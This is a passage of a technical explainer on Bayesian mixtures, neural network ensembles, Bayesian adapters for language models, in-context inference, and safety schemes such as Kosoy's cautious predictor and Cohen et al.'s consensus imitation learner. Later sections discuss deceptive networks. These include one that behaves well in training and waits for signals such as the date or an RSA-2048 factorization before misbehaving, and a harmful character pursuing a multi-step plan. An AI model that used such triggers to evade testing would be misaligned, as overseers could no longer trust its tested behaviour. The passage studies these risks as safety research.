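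Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make a stronger claim, that the ensemble's average is exactly Bayesian. In empirical Bayes, one learns the prior from the data. If any prior is allowed, the one that gives the training data the highest probability puts all its probability on weight settings that fit the data as well as possible. Suppose five training runs each find such a setting, and the prior gives each of them 20 percent. All five fit the data equally well, so the posterior also gives each of them 20 percent, and averaging their predictions under this posterior is the same as taking the ensemble's equal average.

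The proof assumes that every run reaches the best possible fit. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also concede that such a prior may be too strong, because it makes the Bayesian update trivial. Infinitely many priors of this kind are equally good by their criterion, which can't determine which of them best represents uncertainty. They report that Wild and others (2024), who assumed a fixed prior, reached the opposite conclusion, that ensembles are not Bayesian unless developers train the members jointly, with a term that pushes them apart. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether one may choose the prior after seeing the data.

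The bound in a Solomonoff-style guarantee is ln(1/w), where w is the weight the true hypothesis had before any data arrived. A prior that covers only five trained networks gives every other network a weight of zero, so even if the average over the five is exact, the bound is infinite unless one of them is the true hypothesis.

### Language models with Bayesian adapters

For large language models, researchers usually apply Bayesian methods only to a small set of weights added to the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing the original weights W₀ of a layer and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. A square layer with 3,584 inputs has about 12.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 57,344 in total. A posterior over A and B is much easier to work with than one over the whole model.

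*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) describes how these methods developed. Averaging several adapters, or randomly switching off parts of one, improved the models' uncertainty estimates only slightly. The first clear success was a Laplace approximation around a trained adapter. A variational method called BLoB then did better by learning a bell curve for every entry of A, though it needed about 40 percent more trainable parameters.

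Samplawski and colleagues reduce the random part much further. They place a short list of numbers s between the two matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + B · diag(s) · A, and learn a bell curve for each number in s. With rank 8, only eight numbers per adapted layer are random. This let them apply the method to a model with 32 billion parameters, which they called the largest Bayesian language model to date. Earlier adapter methods had been used on models with up to 7 billion.

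Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, applied a more flexible variational distribution to models of 7, 14 and 30 billion parameters. They consider full Bayesian inference infeasible for models of this size. Training took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy shrank by up to 84 percent, while accuracy stayed competitive. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares another adapter method with Laplace and variational approximations, with ensembles of adapters, and with a technique that makes a trained adapter Bayesian without further gradient training.

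A "32-billion-parameter Bayesian model" is therefore almost entirely a point hypothesis. Every sample shares the same pre-trained weights and, in Samplawski and colleagues' method, the same matrices A and B. The samples can represent uncertainty about how to apply what the model has learned to a set of multiple-choice questions, but they are unlikely to include a model that learned a different rule in pre-training. Better calibration also doesn't show that a method has found the true posterior, a point Izmailov and colleagues stress for Bayesian deep learning in general.

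### A Solomonoff-style bound for networks

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves that if someone could compute the full average over network weights, its total error would obey a bound much like the one for Solomonoff's mixture. SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Solomonoff induction.

In Bushnaq's setting, inputs arrive one at a time, the learner gives a probability to each of two labels, and then it sees the correct label and updates. The prior is uniform over a large cube of weight settings. Choose any reference setting θ* in the cube and any tolerance ε. A setting matches the reference if, for every possible input and label, its log-probability (in bits) differs from the reference's by at most ε. After N examples, the expected log losses satisfy

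loss of the average ≤ loss of θ* + N·ε + C

C = log₂( volume of the whole prior / volume of the matching settings )

The proof uses dominance again. Leaving out every setting that doesn't match the reference can only lower the probability the average gives the whole sequence of labels. Each matching setting gives each label at least 2^−ε times the reference's probability, so it gives the whole sequence at least 2^−Nε times its probability under the reference. Multiplying by 2^−C, the matching settings' share of the volume, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

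C is therefore a description length measured by volume. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, but only 50 affect the reference's predictions, and each of these must lie within a particular thousandth of its range. The other 950 can take any value. The matching settings fill (1/1,000)^50 of the cube, so C is about 498 bits. If all 1,000 weights needed the same precision, C would be about 9,966 bits. Free weights add nothing to C, just as a short rule leaves more of a fixed-size file unused, so that more files contain it.

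With a tolerance of 0.001 bits and 100,000 examples, N·ε is 100, and the average loses at most 598 bits more than the reference, or 0.006 bits per example. If halving the tolerance means setting each of the 50 weights twice as precisely, C rises by 50 bits and N·ε falls by 50, so the limit stays the same. With a million examples, the same step would lower N·ε by 500 bits and still raise C by 50. The best tolerance therefore shrinks as the data grow, and in this example the limit rises by about 166 bits for every tenfold increase in N. Solomonoff's limit does not grow with N when the true distribution is on the list. The growth for network weights eventually stops too, because real computers store weights with finite precision. If each weight had 16 bits, specifying all 50 weights with no tolerance would take 800 bits.

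### Why the data need not come from one source

Bushnaq's proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. A weight setting matches the reference only if the two agree on all possible inputs, so they still agree when the inputs change. If a classifier is given animals outdoors and then animals indoors, the same bound covers both periods. But the bound includes the reference's loss, so it is useful only if some weight setting does well on both.

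Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also studies Bayesian learning through volumes of weight settings. Its main results assume that all examples come independently from one distribution. It measures the volume V(ε) of the settings whose average error on that distribution, relative to the true labels, is below ε. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller in a network because many changes to the weights leave the outputs the same. The network then learns faster than its number of weights would suggest.

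Suppose one setting of the weights recognizes animals by their shape and another by the background, and both label outdoor pictures correctly. If the training distribution contains only outdoor pictures, singular learning theory counts both settings in V(ε). Bushnaq's bound does not treat the background classifier as a match for the shape classifier, because the two disagree on indoor pictures. Since the bound has the stricter requirement of agreement on every input, C can be much larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory. Nobody yet knows how much larger it is for real networks. Bushnaq suggests that a form of SGLD, which researchers already use to estimate the learning coefficient, might also estimate C.

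### Networks and bounded machines

Solomonoff's list contains every program, while the weights of one architecture give a limited list of functions. To compare them fairly, Bushnaq also defines a computable version of Solomonoff induction, which runs all programs of a fixed length with fixed time and memory limits. It predicts as well as any efficient program on its list, apart from an extra loss equal to that program's length. Two conjectures would connect this computable version to networks.

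The first is that induction over the bounded machine's programs predicts nearly as well as any setting of a given network's weights. The extra loss would be C, the number of bits needed to describe the architecture to the machine, plus small terms for precision. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

Conversely, the second conjecture is that averaging over a network's weights does nearly as well as any program on the bounded machine, apart from a penalty for the program's length and a fixed penalty for representing the machine in the network. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing the programming language. Bushnaq thinks the second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials,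 and there is little reason to expect a uniform prior over polynomials to behave like a prior over programs.

The second conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that write out intermediate steps, since both can simulate a bounded machine. Some of the weights would implement the machine and others would store its program. A shorter program would leave more weights free and so occupy more volume. The difficulty is keeping the unused weights from disturbing the computation, whatever values they take. In Bushnaq's attempts, each extra bit of program still more than halves the volume, and he isn't sure that being able to simulate the machine is enough for the conjecture to hold.

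Solomonoff induction prefers short programs because of its prior. A commenter on *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the argument, objected that with continuous weights the prior affects only a constant term, while the learning coefficient multiplies a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. A link between learning coefficients and program length would therefore need its own proof. Bushnaq answered that the architecture can supply the preference through the weights that short programs leave free. By the end, they nearly agreed that program length might set an upper limit on the learning coefficient, up to constants. The true coefficient could be lower, because a network may have easier ways to solve a problem than simulating a machine.

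### What the average needs to recover from a change

In principle, Bushnaq's bound restores dominance for networks, because good settings keep some weight however badly they rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shape classifier has a C of 5,000 bits and the background classifier has a C of 3,000. After many outdoor pictures, both still fit, and the background settings have 2^2,000 times as much posterior weight as the shape settings. When the indoor pictures begin, the average gives wrong labels high probability. If the background settings give each correct label a probability of 1 percent and the shape settings give it nearly 100 percent, each picture shifts the odds toward the shape settings by a factor of about 100. After about 300 pictures, the two groups have equal weight, and soon afterwards the average is nearly always right.

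This recovery depends on an exact posterior. At odds of 2^2,000 to one, no feasible number of samples from the outdoor posterior would include a shape classifier, so using the indoor pictures to reweight 720 HMC samples would not help. The sampler would have to run again with the new data, and even HMC might never reach the right region. An approximation can therefore agree with the true average on nearly every familiar picture and still lack the rare settings that the bound depends on.

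If the average stopped updating after the outdoor pictures, it would keep making errors on indoor ones. Izmailov and colleagues similarly computed the HMC average from clean images, then tested it on corrupted ones without updating it. Its poor results don't conflict with Bushnaq's theorem, which allows many errors after a change and assumes that the learner sees the correct labels.

The bound also compares the average only with weight settings of one architecture. A computer could in principle calculate the average to any accuracy, so Putnam's argument applies, and there is some computable sequence that the average never learns.

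The bound gives no guarantee for a single trained network. If training resembles a draw from the posterior, a network trained on the outdoor pictures will almost certainly be a background classifier. It will keep mislabelling animals indoors unless developers train it further or it can adapt based on its input.

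## A single network that computes a mixture

A network with frozen weights can still adapt to its input. For example, a language model that reads ten examples of a new task in its prompt will often handle an eleventh correctly. This is called in-context inference. It is possible because the rule a hypothesis follows can itself be an average over many simpler rules, so one network can be a point hypothesis and still predict as a mixture.

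### Why log loss rewards averaging

Suppose developers produce each training sequence in two steps. They pick a source ν with probability w(ν), then let that source generate the sequence. The network sees the sequence but not which source it came from. Among all training sequences that begin with x, the share that continue with the symbol a is ξ(xa) / ξ(x), which is the mixture's forecast ξ(a | x). If the network gives the next symbol the probabilities q(a | x) instead, its expected log loss after x is

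−Σ ξ(a | x) · log q(a | x) = (the mixture's own expected loss) + (the relative entropy between ξ and q)

The second term is zero only when the two forecasts match. The network therefore does best by making the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over the sources, with each source's frequency in training as its prior weight, and nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it.

Suppose one coin shows heads 20 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Each training sequence comes from one of them, chosen with equal probability. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 start with heads, 400 from the 80 percent coin and 100 from the other. The second flip is also heads in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100. That makes 340 out of 500, so the best forecast after one head is a 68 percent chance of another, which isn't the bias of either coin.

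| Flips so far | Posterior of the 80 percent coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| H | 80% | 68% |
| H, H | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| H, H, H | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| H, H, H, T | 94.1% | 76.5% |

Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 80 percent one by four, and each tail divides them by four. A network can compute the mixture's forecast from the number of heads minus the number of tails, using the same weights at every step. Over 100 flips, a network that ignored its input would lose at least 100 bits on average. A forecaster who knew which coin it was would lose about 72, and the mixture would lose at most one bit more.

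*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out that a trained transformer would match the mixture exactly only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimization. The paper also shows how to examine the posterior behind a forecast. A forecast of 50 percent could come from a posterior that puts all its weight on a fair coin or from one split evenly between our two coins. To tell these apart, one can have the network continue the sequence many times, feeding each generated flip back in as input. If the posterior is split, about half of the long continuations settle near 20 percent heads and the other half near 80 percent.

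Aswadi and colleagues applied this method to a transformer trained on coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. After a prompt of 32 flips with 5 ones, the share of ones in the continuations closely followed the correct posterior. After an empty prompt, the share closely followed the prior.

### Training on the output of random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) replaced the coins with random programs. The researchers designed a programming language with seven instructions, generated programs at random and ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. The networks learned to predict the output, which was up to 256 symbols long. Other networks trained on simpler data, either from Markov sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits, or from 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and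 reversing a string. The researchers compared five architectures in three sizes, including transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

For the Markov sources, an efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched its performance, and larger networks did better in every architecture. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a network that predicts as a mixture does, because the networks can be compared here with the exact mixture.

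Nobody can compute the ideal forecasts for the program data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a looser standard. They took the program behind each output, removed redundant instructions and calculated a log loss from the prior probability of what remained. All the networks beat this standard without seeing the programs. The ideal mixture is certain to meet it too, because its sum includes the generating program. A network that failed would therefore be a poor approximation of the mixture, but passing doesn't show that a network is a close one. Larger networks again did better, and all of them had higher losses on the output of longer programs.

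Some of what the networks learned transferred to other data. Transformers trained only on program output were slightly more accurate than random guessing on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs showed the most transfer to the Markov sources.

*Learning Universal Predictors* gives conditions under which this kind of training would reach Solomonoff induction. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine as a program and recording the output yields samples from Solomonoff's prior. In practice, one has to limit the programs' length, running time and output. As these limits and the number of samples grow without bound, the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's probabilities. A network trained on the data also converges to them if it can represent them and training finds the right weights, an assumption that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. They also prove that the programs can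 be drawn from almost any computable distribution that gives every finite program some probability, because the result is Solomonoff's prior for a different universal machine. They used such a distribution to generate 137 times as many interesting programs.

The experiments were far from that limit. With 500,000 training steps and 128 sequences per step, each network saw at most 64 million sequences. A program that appears once in a trillion draws had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being among them. Solomonoff's mixture would give that program a weight of one in a trillion, which is enough to keep the total squared error below 28 if the program is the true source. The network has to predict the program's output by generalizing from other programs, and its training loss would hardly change if it failed. Li and Teng found this weakness in approximations with a low average loss.

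### Whether ordinary transformers do this

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, not by random programs. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that transformers nevertheless approximate Solomonoff induction, and more closely than other prediction methods do. They list two further hypotheses separately, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a trained transformer approximates Solomonoff induction while processing its input, and the other is that gradient descent approximates it during training.

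In support, they cite proofs that neural networks can imitate any computer program, given enough memory and precision. They also cite evidence that large networks with random weights already contain smaller networks that learn well when trained alone. Training might then give more influence to the useful smaller networks, much as Solomonoff's mixture reweights programs.

Young and Witbrock suggest that one could build a mixture by averaging the weights of networks that imitate different programs, but they note that the averaged network might not be able to track all the programs' memories at once. Weight averaging also failed for language models trained from scratch, as described earlier, which is another reason to doubt that it would work here.

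Experiments by Delétang and others also count against the hypothesis. Transformers generalized well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. Young and Witbrock therefore offer weaker versions of the hypothesis, such as a mixture over simple machines with a fixed number of states. These versions fit the evidence better, but a mixture over a smaller set of machines gives no guarantee for sources outside that set.

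### A blend of two strategies

A network trained on a limited number of sources can predict as a mixture over those sources or over a wider class that includes them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call these the memorizing and the generalizing predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). For our two coins, the memorizing predictor considers only biases of 20 and 80 percent, while a generalizing predictor might start by treating every bias as equally likely. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the memorizing predictor gives heads a probability of 80 percent, and the generalizing predictor gives it 55 percent.

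They trained transformers on three kinds of task: guessing the next ball from an urn, fitting a line to noisy points, and classifying items. The networks came to behave like the memorizing predictor when the training data contained few tasks, and like the generalizing one when it contained many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalized first and switched to memorizing as training continued.

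Wurgaft and colleagues describe each network as a blend,

forecast = p · (memorizing forecast) + (1 − p) · (generalizing forecast)

and derive p from a form of Bayesian updating during training. The evidence for the memorizing predictor grows because it fits the training data better, though more slowly than the number of training steps. Its prior weight is lower because its description has to list every task. They estimate description lengths by compressing the code and data for each predictor, then fit three constants per setting. The blend's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 for line fitting and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, where 1 would be perfect in both cases. For classification, they agreed with the network's 92 percent of the time.

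The result gives some support to the idea that training weighs fit against simplicity. It covers tasks where two predictors explain nearly everything, and sequences from sources the network trained on. The researchers also say that a crucial limitation is the link they draw between description length and what is hard for a transformer to implement.

In the formula, p depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks but not on the current input. Each predictor updates as flips arrive, but their weights stay fixed. If p is 90 percent, the network in the example gives heads a probability of about 77 percent after 55 heads and 45 tails. It would keep giving the memorizing predictor most of the weight even if that predictor's forecasts kept being wrong. A full Bayesian mixture over the two predictors would soon shift its weight to the generalizing one.

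### Tests of Bayesian updating in language models

Bayesian updating has the martingale property, which researchers can test without knowing the model's prior. Before the next observation, the average of the possible updated forecasts, weighted by the model's own probabilities, equals the current forecast. After one head, for example, the two-coin mixture gives heads 68 percent. The forecast rises to 76.5 percent if the next flip is heads and falls to 50 percent if it is tails. Weighting these by their probabilities of 68 and 32 percent gives 68 percent again.

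Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property by having models generate their own additional data in three artificial experiments where the order of the observations carried no information. Forecasts from models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the property over short continuations in some settings, but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning on such data isn't Bayesian. They warn against uses such as filling in the missing half of a clinical trial with a language model, because the result could depend on the order in which the model generates the patients.

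These models learned from text, where order usually matters. A mixture over sources of text would keep some weight on rules such as "alternate heads and tails", which give different probabilities to the next flip and the one after it, so it could fail the test too. The results therefore show that the models don't treat the data as independent flips of one coin, but not whether they approximate some other mixture.

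*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats the question as one of degree. It accepts that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction on data without a meaningful order. But the model's total log loss can still be close to that of a Bayesian predictor. If the relative entropy between the two forecasts averages 0.001 bits per step, the expected extra loss over 1,000 steps is only one bit.

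Researchers have extended the martingale test to the beliefs that models state. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's stated belief before and after it reasons about a question. If the initial belief predicts the direction of the change, the model isn't updating as a Bayesian would. A model might, for example, regularly become more confident in whatever it first believed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a series of answers that a model generates to one question.

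### One mixture, one setting of the weights

A network that matches the two-coin mixture perfectly still comes from one training run. The mixture is over coins, and it doesn't determine which of several networks training found. Suppose every training sequence has 20 flips. Network A counts heads and tails over its whole input, and network B counts only the last 20 flips. The two networks make identical predictions on all the training sequences.

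The two networks respond differently to a longer sequence in which someone swaps the coins. The first 50 flips come from the 80 percent coin and include 40 heads, and later flips come from the 20 percent coin. At the swap, Network A has seen 30 more heads than tails, so it typically needs about 50 more flips before it favors the 20 percent coin. Network B needs about ten. Neither network averages over A and B, and no input can turn one into the other. Which one the developers get depends on how training selects among networks, as it did for the CoinRun agent.

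*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) draws the same distinction. It accepts that small transformers can match exact Bayesian forecasts in controlled tasks, but points out that this doesn't make gradient training a Bayesian update over the network's weights.

In-context inference restores some of what a frozen predictor loses. If a network computes the mixture exactly, Solomonoff-style bounds apply to it for every source in the training distribution, with the source's frequency in training as its prior weight. But the network returns to its prior when a new conversation starts with an empty context. If the same 80 percent coin appears in 1,000 separate conversations, the network may incur extra prediction loss 1,000 times while identifying it.

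### Input from no training source

Suppose the two-coin network predicts 100 flips of a fair coin, which land 55 heads and 45 tails. The exact mixture's total log loss is still guaranteed to be at most one bit more than that of the better of its two coins. But the better one here, the 80 percent coin, loses about 122 bits on these flips, while a fair-coin forecast would lose only 100, and the mixture cannot add a third coin.

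The trained network may not compute the mixture on sequences split evenly between heads and tails. With 100 flips per training sequence, such a split would occur about once in 62 billion sequences, so what the network does there has practically no effect on its training loss. It might interpolate sensibly, as the generalizing predictor does, or produce arbitrary forecasts.

A change as ordinary as a longer sequence can make a trained network predict poorly. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 symbols, and the transformers predicted poorly when test sequences continued to 1,024. This happened even for the Markov sources, where the best transformer had matched the exact mixture at the shorter length. LSTMs held up better. The researchers mainly attribute the failure to the way transformers mark each symbol's position, since positions beyond 256 had never occurred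 in training. A Bayesian mixture would have kept improving as the sequence grew.

### Several characters in one network

A language model's training text includes the words of people and fictional characters with different aims. By the same derivation, the model does best on that text by inferring who is writing and predicting accordingly. A network with fixed weights may therefore behave as if it had different goals after different prompts. Its "goal" would be a posterior over several goal-programs that changes with the input, and ranking those programs by length would at most describe the prior.

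Suppose a model gives a harmful character a probability of 1 percent before it reads the prompt. If the prompt is 1,000 times as likely to appear before that character's words as before anyone else's, the probability rises to 91 percent. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) approaches steering in a similar way, by optimizing a model's posterior over hidden tasks. Its theory covers a setting in which a task is a table of symbol probabilities, which is much simpler than a character.

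A model's earlier output becomes part of its input. When it generates a long text one piece at a time from an exact mixture, each piece is evidence about the character, and the posterior soon settles on one. This gives the same probabilities as drawing one character at the start and keeping it throughout, which is why the continuations in the coin experiment settled near one bias. A harmful character with little weight can therefore still carry out a plan of many steps within one conversation, like the system described earlier that counted its own actions as evidence. If a plan needs a character with a 1 percent weight to appear in five separate conversations, the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion, unless output from earlier conversations carries over to later ones.

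This picture fits a model best before further training. Fine-tuning on an assistant's answers shifts the prior towards that assistant. Reinforcement learning drops the log loss that the derivation depends on, and its reward favors committing to the leading hypothesis. For example, if a network earns a point for each correct guess about the coin, its best choice after one head is to always guess heads, which is right 68 percent of the time. Guessing heads 68 percent of the time and tails otherwise would be right only 56 percent of the time.

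The mixture also doesn't rule out a single goal at the level of the weights. A deceptive network of the kind Hubinger describes could predict every character accurately because doing so serves its own long-term aim. Its outputs on the training text would match those of a network that only predicts. The coin and urn experiments show that networks can represent several sources at once, but these experiments can't distinguish a deceptive network from one that only predicts.

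### Training a cautious predictor on synthetic data

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed using in-context inference to make a predictor safe. The idea is to train a network on a huge variety of synthetic environments, sampled from a simplicity prior such as a version of Solomonoff's with limits on length and computation. At each step the network can make a prediction or ask the user. Asking earns zero, and a prediction earns

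1 − (1 − δ) · max over outcomes i of (p_i + ε) / (q_i + ε)

Here p_i is the probability the network gives to outcome i, q_i is the true probability, and δ and ε are small constants. The reward is δ for a perfect forecast and negative for a forecast that greatly overestimates the probability of some outcome. Kosoy presented the formula as a sketch that was probably not quite right.

In the two-coin example, with δ at 0.1 and ε small enough to ignore, the best possible forecast after two heads is 80 percent. It earns 0.1 if the coin is the 80 percent one and loses 2.6 if it isn't, for an average of about −0.06, so the network should ask. After three heads, the average is about +0.06, so the network should predict. A network that learned this rule would track competing hypotheses and ask while their predictions still differed too much.

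Hubinger replied that nothing ensures the network found by training optimizes this reward. Training returns one network, and a deceptive one could earn the same reward as long as it judged that it was still in training. Kosoy answered that the network could not distinguish training from deployment. The synthetic environments contain no information about the real world, and if the real environment is like another draw from the same prior, deployment looks like one more training environment. Mistakes in the synthetic environments also harm nobody, and developers could compare the network's score with the theoretical optimum. If a network handles 3,000 random environments without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such environments.

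Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could learn in such isolation. He expected developers to fine-tune it on real data, which would outweigh the effects of the synthetic training. A system with access to text from the internet could work out the date, or check whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too hard to factor today. It could wait for such a signal before misbehaving, and no number of random tests would produce one. Kosoy replied that Hubinger was objecting to the assumption of realizability, and Hubinger agreed.

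They also disagreed about what training can find. Kosoy argued that a network able to deceive must contain the knowledge that its prediction is false, so a search powerful enough to find that network could also find one that uses this knowledge to abstain. Hubinger thought the network that abstains would probably be more complex than the deceptive one and harder for gradient descent to find.

The later experiments with random programs support part of each position. Networks learned near-perfect mixtures for simple sources, as Kosoy's plan requires, but training on program output improved performance on other tasks only a little. The networks' failure on longer sequences also shows that behavior in deployment can easily differ from behavior in training without any deception.

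Even with realizability, the guarantee depends on how much weight the prior gives to the real environment, as Kosoy noted. A network could have a low failure rate across all synthetic environments and still always fail in a rare one. To limit failures to 1 percent in an environment with a prior weight of one in a million, the average failure rate would have to be below one in 100 million, and confirming that would take about 300 million tests. For an environment that takes 100 bits to specify, it would take more than 10^32 tests. Developers could reduce the number of tests by making the synthetic environments more like the real world, but that would also give the network the information that Hubinger expects a deceptive network to use.

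## Safety guarantees that need several hypotheses

In Kosoy's proposal, one trained network has to recognize when it should ask for help. A learner can instead keep a list of hypotheses and ask whenever their predictions differ. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves guarantees for such a learner, which imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job. Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, so a single mistake can have permanent effects.

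### Acting only on agreement

The hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. Each one gives a probability to every possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The learner starts with a prior weight for each model and repeats four steps:

1. It updates the posterior on the actions the demonstrator has chosen. Its own actions don't count as evidence, so a harmful action can't make a harmful model look more probable.
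2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α (alpha) times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in this set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

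Suppose four models have posterior weights of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, and α is 0.1. The second model has a third of the combined weight of the top two, so it stays in the set. The third has about 8 percent of the combined weight of the top three, so it drops out, and so does the fourth. If the first model gives "left" 70 percent and "right" 30 percent, and the second gives each 50 percent, the learner goes left with 50 percent probability, goes right with 30 percent and asks with 20 percent.

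As long as the true model is in the set, the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it can't choose an action that the demonstrator would never take. An action's total probability can be slightly higher than the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator may also take it when the learner asks. If the first model is the true one, "right" happens 36 percent of the time, which is 1.2 times the demonstrator's own rate of 30 percent. In general, this factor is at most 1 plus the probability of asking.

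### Why the true model stays in the set

If w is the prior weight of the true model, Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(the true model is in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. When the demonstrator takes action a, this inverse is multiplied by ξ(a)/μ(a), where ξ is the mixture's forecast and μ is the true model's. Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, this factor is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by μ(a) and adding them up leaves the sum of ξ(a). A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The inverse starts at 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it doesn't, the true model's posterior weight is at least α, which keeps the model in the set because the weights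 add up to 1.

With w = 1/1,024 and α = 1/102,400, the true model has at least a 99 percent chance of staying in the set forever. Another model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly for years can't displace it, because the ratio of two models' weights stays the same while they predict equally well.

### How often the learner asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and m the number of possible actions. The bound on requests is

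expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ m · (24/w + 12) / α³

A finite sum means requests become rare, though they may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the count would keep growing.

For two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound on requests is about 5 × 10^19, compared with 6.9 for the bound on the mixture's total squared error for a source with the same prior weight. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound on requests grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness. They don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

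The earlier list of 1,024 switching rules shows that no proof could bring the number of requests down to ln(1/w) for all lists of models. Suppose the demonstrator prints 1 forever. At each of the first 1,023 steps, one surviving rule predicts a 0 and the others predict a 1. All of them are in the set, so no symbol has a positive probability under every rule, and the learner asks. Each answer eliminates one rule, so the learner asks 1,023 times, makes no mistakes, and never asks again. Static MDL made 1,023 mistakes on a slightly tilted version of this list, so the consensus rule has replaced each mistake with a request. On a similar list with 2^30 rules, it would ask about a billion times. The mixture does better because it gives a rule with a thousandth of the weight a thousandth of the influence, while the consensus rule lets that rule force a request by disagreeing with the others.

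Models that disagree early cause much less trouble. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits after getting good evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs with α at 10^−14, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, or one for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the number of questions is about 2 × 10^50.

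Another theorem limits the probability of any bad event based on how probable the event would be if the demonstrator always acted. It assumes that the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action. The limit is extremely loose: with 1,000 steps, two actions, and the same w and α as above, it falls below 100 percent only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below 1 in 10^163,000,000. The guarantee is therefore most useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

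### With one model, nothing disagrees

If the developers set α to 1, the set contains only the top-ranked model. The lowest probabilities in the set are then that model's own, which add up to 1, so the learner never asks. The theorem's lower bound on the probability that the set contains the true model becomes 1 − 1/w, which is zero or less and so guarantees nothing.

A single trained network also has only one hypothesis. If it gives two actions 50 percent each, it may only be predicting a demonstrator who chooses at random. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent that ran to the right had no second hypothesis that recommended a different action. A learner that also had "get the coin" among its hypotheses would have asked for guidance at the first level where the two rules led in different directions.

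Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) describes a general version, which he calls the consensus algorithm. The hypotheses can be the top 100 in a Bayesian posterior, or 100 networks trained with different starting weights and settings. The system answers only when all the hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks for feedback and removes those that were wrong. If at least one of the 100 is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, a harmful one can only agree with it or prevent an answer by disagreeing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows how to meet a condition like this with an exact posterior. The theorem doesn't cover repeated training, where the networks may all share a mistake.

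### Harmful models that outweigh the true one

Cohen announced the result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The comments focused on deceptive models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a false prediction would do great damage.

One commenter described a case much like the switching rules, in which every wrong model fails on a different occasion and the learner has to ask each time. The commenter also guessed that an accurate model of a person has a prior weight w below 2 to the minus 100 trillion, which would rule out any method that needs 1/w requests. Cohen agreed that the case was possible but thought it unrealistic at the start of learning. If the demonstrator writes a paragraph, at least half of the models that outweigh the true one will probably have predicted something else, so each answer eliminates many models. Later, when only models that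 can predict well remain, the number of requests would depend on how much the deceptive ones outweigh the true one.

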